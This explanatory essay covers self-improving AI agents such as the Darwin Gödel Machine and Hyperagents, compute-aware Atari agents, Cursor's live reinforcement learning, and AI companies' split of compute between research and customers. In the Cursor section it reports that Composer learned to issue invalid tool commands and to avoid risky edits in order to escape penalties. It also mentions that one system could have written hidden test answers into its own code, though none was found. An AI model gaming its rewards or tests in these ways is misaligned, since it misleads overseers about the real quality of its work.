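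- Play is exploring out of curiosity when the machine has no goals left or does not know how to reach them. A person should supervise, because exploration can be dangerous.
- Dreaming takes place when nobody is there to supervise. The machine disconnects from its surroundings, processes the events it has stored, makes its skills run faster and invents tasks for the next period of play.

Skills become faster much as programs do under a just-in-time compiler. The group's own system, AERA, looks for chains of reasoning that have proved useful and reliable and compiles them into faster code.

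In this scheme, most improvement happens when the machine has little else to do, so it reduces output only slightly. That makes sense for a household robot that stands idle at night. A machine with an endless queue of tasks would hardly ever play or dream, even if it had years left to benefit. In the constant-rate model, a machine with a long horizon should do nearly the opposite, improving first and doing tasks later. The scheme does not include a formula for weighing improvement against tasks. Steunebrink and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good schedule is a challenge for a machine with limited resources, because examining the options also takes time.

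### Agents that pay for their own compute

A program can also learn by trial and error how much to compute, without proofs or explicit estimates. The Atari experiment in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* penalized programs for the compute they used. It modified a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard program that learns to play video games from the rewards it receives. An ordinary DQN makes 12 decisions per second of play. The modified version, Compute DQN, chooses both an action and how long to repeat it, so it can make between 1.5 and 12 decisions per second.

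For each game, the experimenters set the penalty for making a decision to the average reward per decision of a fully trained ordinary DQN, so an agent that played exactly like the ordinary one would lose its entire reward to penalties. Both versions had a training budget of 40 million decisions, and the experimenters trained each one ten times on each of 46 games.

Compute DQN averaged 3.6 decisions a second and got higher scores on 75% of the games. Its largest gain was 487%, and its largest loss was 30%. It also learned to make more decisions when they mattered. In the table-tennis game Pong, it made more just before hitting the ball and fewer while the ball travelled away. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, it made more as the ball sped up and fewer when the ball was trapped behind the wall.

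In Breakout, the agent halved its decision rate early in training, when it played badly and its decisions gained it little. As its play improved, it made decisions more often again. This agrees with Russell and Wefald's definition, under which a computation has little value if the program cannot use it to get a better result. The experimenters also varied the penalty for each decision from a tenth to ten times the original. At higher penalties, the agents made fewer decisions. This hardly affected the score in Pong, but it reduced scores in Breakout and Asterix, a game of collecting and dodging objects.

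Part of the gain in score probably came from making fewer decisions per second. When the experimenters fixed an ordinary DQN at four decisions a second, Compute DQN beat it on only 61% of 44 games. Choosing the rate moment by moment still helped on average, but a designer could have saved much of the same compute by picking a lower fixed rate. Compute DQN also played more of each game during training, because more frames passed between its decisions. The experimenters doubt that this explains the higher scores, since scores did not rise most in the games where Compute DQN saved the most compute.

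The measured saving doesn't include the compute used to set the price, which involved training an ordinary DQN for each game. In a real application, the price could be based on an electricity bill or on the value of other work the machine could do.

Nor could the agent shift compute from playing to learning, because each decision triggered both.

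## What experiments with self-improving agents show

An agent that edits its own code can work on improvement separately from tasks, which the Atari programs could not do. In most experiments so far, though, researchers have fixed the split in advance. They let the agent improve itself for a set number of rounds, then measure how well it does tasks. These experiments therefore don't show how an agent would divide its own time, but they show how much compute a period spent only on self-improvement uses and how much the agent's performance improves. A few also test whether the gains compound.

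### Where the compute goes

The language model's parameters usually stay frozen in these experiments. The agent edits the code around the model, such as its instructions, its tools and the order in which it uses them. In each round, a rule first selects an existing version of the agent. A model reads the logs of that version's failures and proposes a change, which the agent makes in a copy of its own code. The new version attempts some test tasks, and the system keeps it if it works well enough.

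All of this, including the tests, is improvement compute. In a 100-round run reported in *Hyperagents*, making changes used about 33 million tokens and testing them used about 51 million, about 60% of the total. These figures exclude the computer time spent simulating robots in some of the tests.

Some agents improve themselves while doing a task instead of in a separate run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes one, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while solving a software problem.

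### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests. The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. It keeps an archive of every later version that can still edit code, including versions that score worse than their parents.

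The system picks parents from the archive at random, but favours versions that score well and have few working offspring. For example, a version that solves 50% of its test tasks and has no offspring is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves 20%. Once the higher-scoring version has ten offspring, the two are about equally likely to be picked. Because the choice is random, poor versions always have some chance of leading to a better one.

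Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in six languages. Each new version first attempted ten tasks. On SWE-bench, versions that could still edit code attempted 50 more, and the best attempted another 140.

The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on the Polyglot test tasks. For instance, it gave itself more precise editing tools and began to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The researchers also tested simpler versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements never helped produce further ones. Another had no archive and always changed the latest working version.

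| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New versions that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% | – |
| Full system | 50% | 38% | 51% |
| Original agent makes all changes | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% | 33% |
| Always changes the best version | 39.7% | 30% | – |

The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly for using the language models. The run in which the original agent made all the changes cost about $10,000, as did the run without an archive. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that price, testing 80 agents on ten tasks each, and the 41 or so that could still edit code on 50 more, would cost about $16,600, or three quarters of the total. This estimate is rough, since the same calculation for the two cheaper runs gives more than the $10,000 that each cost in total.

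### Getting more from each test

If testing uses most of the compute, a system can save a lot by choosing its tests well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in the Self-Improving Coding Agent (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), the best version so far always makes the next change. One part of the agent studies past results and proposes an improvement, another part writes the code, and a separate check follows.

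With this selection rule, Zhang and colleagues' own system reached 39.7% on SWE-bench instead of 50%. The rule never builds on a version that scores worse than the current best, even if that version would have led to something better. The ancestry of their best SWE-bench agent included two such drops in score, at rounds 4 and 56. This comparison tests only the selection rule, because the rest of the Self-Improving Coding Agent differed from their system.

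The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues published later in 2025, either tests an existing version again or creates a new one after each test. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that it creates a new version whenever the number of tests so far, raised to a fixed power between 0 and 1, is at least the number of versions. If the power is 0.6, it has about 16 versions after 100 tests and 63 after 1,000. That is an average of 6 to 16 tests per version, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gave 60 SWE-bench tests to every version that could still edit code.

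To choose which version to test next, the machine draws a random success rate for each one from the range that fits its results so far, then tests the version with the highest draw. A version that has solved one task out of two sometimes gets a high draw because it could still be excellent, but one that has solved 10 out of 50 rarely does, so weak versions use up few tests.

The machine chooses which version to change next by pooling each version's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose version A solved 6 of its 10 tasks and its descendants solved 36 of 90, while version B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants 56 of 90. A has the better score on its own, but B and its descendants solved 60 of 100 tasks, compared with 42 for A and its descendants, so the machine will usually build on B. Pooling also makes each test more useful, because a test of one version provides evidence about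 all its ancestors.

The Mendel Gödel Machine, published in August 2026, keeps this method of choosing tests but gets more information from the results. Earlier systems based each change on a single failed attempt. The Mendel system can also compare one version's attempts at two tasks, or two versions' attempts at the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on four parts of the agent's code, one of them faulty. Picking a part at random gives a one-in-four chance of finding the fault. If a second task failed for the same reason and depends on only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two.

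Liu and colleagues proved that such comparisons help in a simplified model, and ran simulations in which every type of change used the same amount of compute. In practice, reading two logs takes more tokens than reading one, although the comparisons need no extra tests. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The resulting code scored 96.9% with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a larger model would probably have done better with the original code too.

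### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns failures into proposals. That step was specific to coding, and the agent could not change it. *Hyperagents*, first published in March 2026 and revised in November, combines the part that does tasks and the part that makes changes in one program, and the agent can edit both. The selection rule, the tests and the number of rounds stay fixed.

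On Polyglot, this system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it did better on other kinds of work. After 100 rounds, it predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers with 71% accuracy, while the Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero. When the researchers rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's proposal step by hand for the new tasks, the modified version scored 59%, which was not significantly different from 71%.

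The starting agent also scored zero, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so much of the rise to 71% could have come from fixing the format.

The researchers then tested whether a better improvement procedure would help with a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They took agents from the earlier runs and let them make changes for 50 rounds, but froze the improvement procedure. In some runs they carried over only one of the agent's two parts.

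| Carried over from earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task-solving part only | 10 points |
| Improvement procedure only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The improvement procedure accounted for nearly all the benefit. During the earlier runs, the agents had added tools for tracking scores across versions and a memory for recording what had worked. The memory included a note that a recent change had made the agent accept far too many papers, so the next version could correct the problem. Here too, some of the gain came from fixing the output format. Random guesses among the four possible grades would be right 25% of the time.

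*Hyperagents* also describes the agent that adjusted its strategy to the number of rounds left. The system told the agent this number, but not how to use it. The agent added a rule to its own instructions. With more than five rounds left, it should consider fundamental changes, such as a new architecture. With three to five left, it should refine what it had and fix known bugs. With one or two left, it should make only critical fixes and changes it was confident about.

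In a run of 100 rounds, this rule calls for bold changes for about the first 95, so the horizon matters only near the end, as in the turnpike models. But every round was an improvement round, so the agent was choosing between risky and safe improvements rather than between improvement and tasks. *Hyperagents* does not measure whether the rule raised the agent's score.

### How many tasks would repay a run?

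By a rough calculation from published costs, the $22,000 Darwin Gödel Machine run pays for itself after the final agent solves about 1,260 SWE-bench tasks. An attempt at a task costs about $5.83 ($350 ÷ 60), so the run cost as much as 3,770 attempts. The starting agent solves 20% of tasks and the final agent solves 50%, which reduces the attempts needed per solved task from five to two. At three attempts saved per solved task, it takes about 1,260 solved tasks to save 3,770 attempts.

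The calculation makes five assumptions:

- An attempt costs the same with either agent.
- The final agent also solves 50% of the operator's own tasks.
- The operator has plenty of tasks, can tell at no cost which attempts succeeded, and cares only about how many tasks get solved.
- The operator continues to use the same model at the same price.
- The operator could not have obtained an equally good agent for less.

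The assumption of equal costs is probably wrong, because Zhang and colleagues say that their better agents cost more to run, though they do not say how much more. If an attempt by the final agent costs twice as much, each solved task saves only the cost of one attempt by the original agent, and the break-even point rises to 3,770 tasks. If it costs two and a half times as much, the run never recovers its cost. An agent's score can therefore rise from 20% to 50% without any gain in efficiency if the agent uses more compute on each task.

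The result depends less on the success rate. If the final agent solves only 40% of the operator's tasks, it saves 2.5 attempts per solved task, and the break-even point is about 1,510.

The last assumption was false for most operators at the time of the experiment. OpenHands, a free, human-designed agent, solved 51% of the same SWE-bench tasks with the same model. An operator who could install OpenHands had no reason to pay $22,000 for an agent that solved 50%. The run would have been worth its cost only as research or for work that no good existing agent could do.

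### A better agent or a better improver?

A rising score does not show that gains compound. The test is whether a new improver, given the same starting point and improvement budget as the old one, produces better agents. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* adds that both improvers should have the same outside help, that the budget should include the compute used to find the new improver, and that researchers should record any tasks on which the resulting agents got worse.

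The Darwin Gödel Machine passes part of this test. Starting from the same agent and running for the same number of rounds, the full system reached 50% on SWE-bench and the system with a fixed improver reached 39%. The full system also produced more versions that could still edit code, which suggests it had become better at changing itself. But it cost more than twice as much, so the fixed improver could have run for twice as long on the same budget. Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed improver's gains soon tapered off, so the extra rounds might not have helped much.

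The grading experiment in *Hyperagents* is better evidence because it separates the improvement procedure from the agent's skill at tasks. But the experiment matches the number of rounds rather than compute, and a modified agent may use more compute per round. The paper acknowledges that it did not compare methods at equal compute.

The advantage of the better improver also faded with time. After the agents had edited their improvement procedures for 200 rounds, those that started with a procedure from earlier runs reached 64% accuracy in grading and those without one reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older procedure gave agents a head start, which helps most when an operator has little time.

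The earlier run that provided this head start used about 84 million tokens, by the paper's figures. Another 50 rounds on the grading task used about 22 million more, for a total of 106 million tokens and an accuracy of 63%. Starting from nothing and running for 200 rounds uses about 88 million tokens and reaches 61%. Developing the improver first would therefore have used more tokens if grading were the only new task. With two new tasks of the same kind, it would have used 128 million tokens instead of 176 million. This estimate assumes that the run from nothing needed all 200 rounds and that the earlier run had no other use, although it also produced agents for reviewing papers and training robots.

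A self-improving system should also have to beat a good conventional method. In a small experiment in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, programs learned a hidden rule by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions. Each program needed 12 questions to learn the whole rule, but asking them in a good order let it answer more cases along the way. When the mix of cases changed, a program that revised its list of questions could answer 50% of cases on average while it was still learning, compared with 9% for a program that kept its old list. But a simple fixed method, which always asked the question that would settle the most sample cases, reached 53% and examined one sixty-fifth as many samples.

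*Hyperagents* found something similar when it let agents rewrite the rule for selecting parents. These agents averaged 49% across paper review and robot training, compared with 43% under random selection and 53% under a human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

These experiments show that a system can become a better improver, but they do not show that improvement accelerates. To test that, researchers would need to compare several generations of improvers at equal budgets and check whether each improved enough on the last to offset ideas becoming harder to find.

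### Plateaus, luck and overfitting

The November version of *Hyperagents* reports that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds. It suggests this may be because the tasks never change, and proposes generating new ones as the agent improves. A fixed benchmark can also measure only a limited amount of progress. The Mendel Gödel Machine scores 93.3% on Polyglot, so it can gain at most 6.7 points there, no matter how well it can improve itself.

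Luck can make progress look larger than it is. Suppose 40 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 40%. If every result is independent, the best of them will score about 54% on a test of 60 tasks by chance alone. The real effect is probably smaller, because all versions attempt the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues reduced this effect by testing the leading versions on 140 more tasks. In the example, that would lower the winner's score to about 44%, which is still 4 points too high because it includes the lucky results from the first 60 tasks.

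An agent may also overfit, making changes that suit the test tasks but help little with others. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark, where it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gap was much smaller in *Hyperagents*, where the gains were 20 points on the search tasks and 18 on the full benchmark.

The model proposing changes to the Darwin Gödel Machine could see the hidden tests for tasks the agent had failed, so it could have written the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes and found no sign of this. They also tested the final agents with other models and on the other benchmark, where stored answers would not have helped.

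| Final agent developed on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

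The agent developed on SWE-bench kept much of its advantage, and did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent developed on that benchmark. The Polyglot agent had been tested with o3-mini during its search, and was hardly better than the starting agent when it ran on a Claude model. An operator who expects to change models within months should therefore test whether the gain remains after the change. If it does not, only the tasks done before the change can help offset the compute used by the run.

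## When task work also pays for growth or teaches the system

A machine-hour spent on a customer's question can add to growth in two ways that the models so far leave out. The operator can sell the answer and buy more machines with the money, which raises the compute stock, *C*. The work can also produce experience that makes the system better at later tasks, which raises efficiency, *A*. In both cases, moving machines from tasks to improvement gives up some growth as well as some output.

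### Growing by serving customers

Suppose a machine costs $50,000 and earns $30,000 a year after electricity and other running expenses. If the operator spends all of this on new machines, each machine that serves customers pays for 0.6 of another every year. Let *h* now stand for this rate, at which the compute stock grows when every machine serves customers, instead of for the risk of cancellation. With an improvement share of *s*, the compute stock grows at *h*(1 − *s*) and efficiency grows at *g* × *s*, as in the constant-rate model. The system's capacity, meaning what it could produce with every machine on tasks, is *A* × *C*. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so capacity grows at

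*h*(1 − *s*) + *g* × *s*.

If *h* exceeds *g*, every machine should serve customers, even if the operator cares only about growth. With *h* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.5, ten years of serving customers multiplies capacity by 403 and produces output throughout, while ten years of improving the system multiplies capacity by 148.

If *g* is higher than *h*, improvement should still come first but stop sooner. In the ten-year example without revenue, the operator switches to tasks two years before the end. With *h* = 0.3, the same backward calculation puts the switch 3.1 years before the end, and total output rises from 109 to 161. The formula for the switching point is the discounting formula with *h* in place of ρ, because output sold early has longer to earn a return.

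These all-or-nothing answers again depend on constant returns. Customer work can have diminishing returns, as research can, because an operator would serve the best-paying customers first. If growth from each route rises with the square root of the share of machines assigned to it, as in the earlier example for research, capacity grows at *h*√(1 − *s*) + *g*√*s*. Growth is then fastest when *s* = *g*²/(*g*² + *h*²), or 41% in the example.

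| Improvement share | Growth rate, constant returns | Growth rate, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 41% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With diminishing returns, a mix gives much faster growth than either extreme. The operator does not need to find the best share exactly, because any share between 20% and 65% gives at least 97% of the best growth rate. Even if *h* were twice *g*, a fifth of the machines should still work on improvement.

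The model also assumes that a machine earns the same amount each year no matter how efficient it becomes. That is roughly right if competitors improve as fast and prices fall to match. If the operator could keep charging the same price per task, better software would also raise revenue per machine, and improvement would be worth more than the formula implies.

### Are customers waiting, and are chips for sale?

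An operator can sell more output only if there is demand for it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers the world's stock of two recent Nvidia chip models, about 3.4 million chips at the end of 2025. It estimates that these chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests when running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The estimate falls to only 500 million when each request includes 128,000 tokens of material, as when an agent works on a large body of code.

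If every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily supply this if requests were short, but perhaps not if they were long. Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown about tenfold.

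The two growth rates are not directly comparable. Providers cannot process more tokens than their machines can handle, so some of the tenfold growth must have come from smaller models, more efficient software or machines that had been doing something else. The tenfold figure does not measure how many customers were turned away. Epoch AI also warns that nobody knows which models processed the tokens, and that prices changed over the period. Anthropic's cuts to its customers' quotas at peak hours are more direct evidence of a shortage.

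Supply has since grown faster for the work that was scarcest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 analysis which found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. That growth in agent capacity is still less than half the earlier growth in tokens, so in 2026 a company with more machines could probably have found customers for them, at least for running agents. If the shortage continues, prices for the largest models should rise, which would raise *h* for anyone who already owns machines.

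The operator must also be able to buy machines with its revenue. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year to expand its capacity. Its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A single company's computing power can grow faster than the chip supply if the company takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. But companies can't all increase their shares at once. If they all spend their revenue on chips, they bid up the price, and *h* falls for all of them.

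Delays can also change which use of compute produces faster growth. In the example, if a year passes between earning the money and switching on the new machines, growth from customer work alone falls from 0.6 to about 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 from improvement alone.

Companies can also pay for machines with money from investors or from their other businesses. By the measure in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest data-centre owners reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the quarter before. How outside money affects the best split depends on why it arrives:

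- If investors pay the same amount whatever the company does, growth rises equally at every improvement share, and the best share stays the same.
- If each dollar of revenue persuades investors to add another, *h* doubles.
- If investors respond to research results instead, improvement also brings in machines, and its share should rise.
- If investors already pay for every chip the company can get, revenue buys no additional machines. *h* is then effectively zero, and a company that cares only about growth has no reason to serve customers except to learn from them.

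### Learning by doing

In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, Arrow (1962) proposed that technical progress comes from experience in production, whereas economists in the 1950s had treated it as something that happened over time. He cited the engineer T. P. Wright, who found in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft's frame is proportional to *N*^(−1/3), where *N* is the number built so far. Each doubling of *N* reduces the labour by about 21%, so the eighth frame takes half as much labour as the first, and the 64th takes a quarter. Arrow also cited an ironworks at Horndal in Sweden, where output per hour rose by nearly 2% a year for 15 years without any new investment.

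In *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, Geanakoplos recounts that Arrow concluded from studies of learning that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. This is in tension with Wright's curve, which seems to show that building more of the same thing is enough. Arrow therefore measured experience by total past investment instead of total output, reasoning that workers keep facing new problems as they use new machines.

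In the two-route model, let *u* be the rate at which efficiency grows through use alone when every machine does tasks. Capacity then grows at (*h* + *u*)(1 − *s*) + *g* × *s*, and an operator who cares only about growth should serve customers if *h* + *u* exceeds *g*. With *h* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, *u* must exceed 0.2. But a constant *u* is optimistic. On Wright's curve, learning slows in a factory that builds the same number of frames every year, because each doubling of its total output takes longer than the last.

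Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, argued that learning from any one technology eventually stops. For centuries, European farmers used a harness that choked their horses, and practice with it did not lead them to a better one. But inventions also need practice, because most start out worse than the technologies they are meant to replace. Waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48.2% of the primary power in American manufacturing in 1869, a century after James Watt's improved steam engine.

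In Young's model, learning from production eventually stops without new inventions, and new inventions cannot compete without production experience. If research is expensive or markets are small, nobody invents anything, and faster learning makes no difference. If research is cheap and markets are very large, invention outpaces experience, and a research subsidy has no effect on long-run growth. Between these extremes, both invention and production experience limit growth. An AI company in this middle range should both work on new models and serve customers, even if its only goal is to have the best possible system later.

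### Models that train on live use

Unlike a human worker, a language model with frozen parameters does not automatically learn on the job. For the model to learn from use, its developer has to record what happened, turn the records into a training signal, and use improvement compute to train on it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has done this with two models.

Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is *p* − 0.25, so the model should show it only if *p* is above 25%. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and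 Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to ignore.

Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that writes and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests the new version before release. In trials that compared versions on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles or how much compute this took, so we cannot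 use the break-even rule to judge whether it was worthwhile.

Live feedback can also reward the wrong behavior. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor corrected both rewards, but finding and fixing such faults takes staff time and further training.

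A longer trial suggests that gains from use can take time to appear. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks potential customers for sales staff and learns from the results. Over 160 days, it raised sales by 8.7% in one province and 4.7% in another, compared with control groups. The smaller gain was barely statistically significant, and the system took longer to benefit from feedback in that province.

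Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, tested how much an agent can learn if each user judges its work only once. They gave a small model 1,800 research tasks and 2,000 office tasks, with a language model playing the user. Training on the one attempt and its score raised the average score by 5.6 points on the research tasks but lowered it by 0.4 on the office tasks. A single score measures the quality of one attempt but doesn't show what would have worked better.

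Their own method makes seven more attempts at each task, in copies of the original files, when the machines are free. The original model then marks them against a checklist based on the user's feedback. This raised the gains to 10.7 and 4.5 points. The simpler method still gained less on the research tasks when it was given twice as many training updates to match the training compute.

If all attempts take equal compute, this method uses seven eighths of its compute for improvement, before counting marking and training. The user's task supplies the problem and the feedback, but most of the learning comes from work the user didn't ask for. Like writing notes before a user's questions arrive, this extra work takes little compute away from other tasks only when machines would otherwise be idle.

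### When use teaches little

Repetitive tasks can teach the system nothing. A model trained with Tan and colleagues' method learns from differences between attempts at the same task, so if all seven attempts get the same score, it learns nothing. A model that already answers a common question correctly gains nothing from answering it a million more times. More repetitions help only when the circumstances vary, as they do when Tab makes the same kind of decision in millions of different programs.

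Feedback may also be missing or slow. Cursor usually learns within an hour whether a user liked an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours on longer tasks. Feedback would then be less frequent, though each judgement would cover a complete piece of work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that companies more often use this kind of learning where repeated decisions produce detailed records and frequent feedback, and usually limit it to one narrow part of a larger system. Ordinary conversation is harder to learn from because people rarely say whether an answer helped. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) improved models with feedback from a fixed collection of real conversations, leaving continual learning from live users to future work.

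A system can sometimes improve even when feedback is poor. In a short test by Tan and colleagues, their method still improved the model when half the feedback was missing, and even when most of it was misleading, because the checklist also drew on the task itself. The feedback came from simulated users, though, and real users' mistakes may be harder to handle.

A developer can also obtain experience without serving the customers itself, by acquiring records of their use, just as it can raise money from investors instead of earning revenue. Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained the model Grok 4.5 partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor's records of programmers working with agents. According to *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026), SpaceXAI had by then agreed to buy Cursor.

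Many businesses forbid their suppliers to train on confidential documents or code, so serving them brings in money but no training data. If a company is allowed to learn from only a quarter of its task compute, *u* could fall to a quarter of its value. The loss will be smaller if that quarter covers most of the problems its customers bring, and larger if the unfamiliar problems are in the confidential work.

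## How AI companies have divided their compute

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute between research and customers. Outsiders rely on press reports and stock-market filings, which cover only a few companies and give spending in dollars instead of machine-hours. These figures still show roughly what share of the spending has gone to improving the systems and what that money bought.

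### What research budgets pay for

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). About $500 million of that went to final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data (training material generated by models) and other development work. These figures exclude the compute used to serve customers, so they don't show what share of OpenAI's total compute went to improving its systems.

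MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how much of it went to final training runs. They took the number of operations needed to train each released model and converted it to dollars, using a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and assuming that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in the main stage of training. Because a company pays for research before it releases a model, they matched each year's spending with the models released one quarter later.

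By this method, final runs made up 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Total research compute at these companies was therefore about four to ten times the compute used for final runs. Some of the research will also help later models, but counting only the final run in the break-even rule will greatly underestimate the compute needed for an improvement.

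The difference between the companies may be smaller than it looks. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's figure falls to 12.2%. That is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could subtract the cost of training these models but not the cost of the research behind them.

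Companies that follow the leaders can copy methods that already work, so they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

### Research and customers in 2025

Epoch AI has figures for both research and inference at three companies, which give a rough improvement share for each. The data for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on reports by The Information, a technology news site. According to these reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025 and expected $4.5 billion of revenue with a gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, so those costs would be 60% of $4.5 billion, or $2.7 billion.

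| Company | Period | Research compute | Inference compute | Improvement share | Revenue per dollar of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | $1.39 |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | $3.00 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | $1.67 |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. If part of the $2.7 billion went to other costs, such as customer support, the improvement share was higher than 60%. For MiniMax, Epoch AI gives $142 million over nine months, while Denain and Wu give $141 million over twelve, so one of the periods is probably wrong. If the money covered a full year, MiniMax's improvement share would fall to about 74%.

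None of these companies earned enough from customers to pay for its compute. Anthropic earned $1.67 in revenue for each dollar it spent on inference, so it would have had to use 60% of its compute for customers to cover the compute bill alone. It used about 40%, and investors paid the rest of the bill.

### Anthropic's filing in 2026

Anthropic filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In the first half of the year, the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $16.286 billion of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the compute went to research and development, and less than a third served customers, a share that Downing describes as an estimate in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).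 If the rest was all research, more than two thirds of the compute went to improving the system.

A third of $8.945 billion is $2.98 billion, so each dollar of compute that served customers brought in at least $5.46. That is more than three times the figure for 2025, although part of the rise may come from differences in what the two sources count as serving customers. At the new rate, Anthropic could have paid for all its compute by using 18% of it for customers. Using two thirds of its compute for improvement no longer required outside money, as it would have in 2025.

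This calculation uses an average, and the next machine may earn much less than the average. If Anthropic had already served everyone willing to pay, adding another machine to serve customers would have brought in no revenue.

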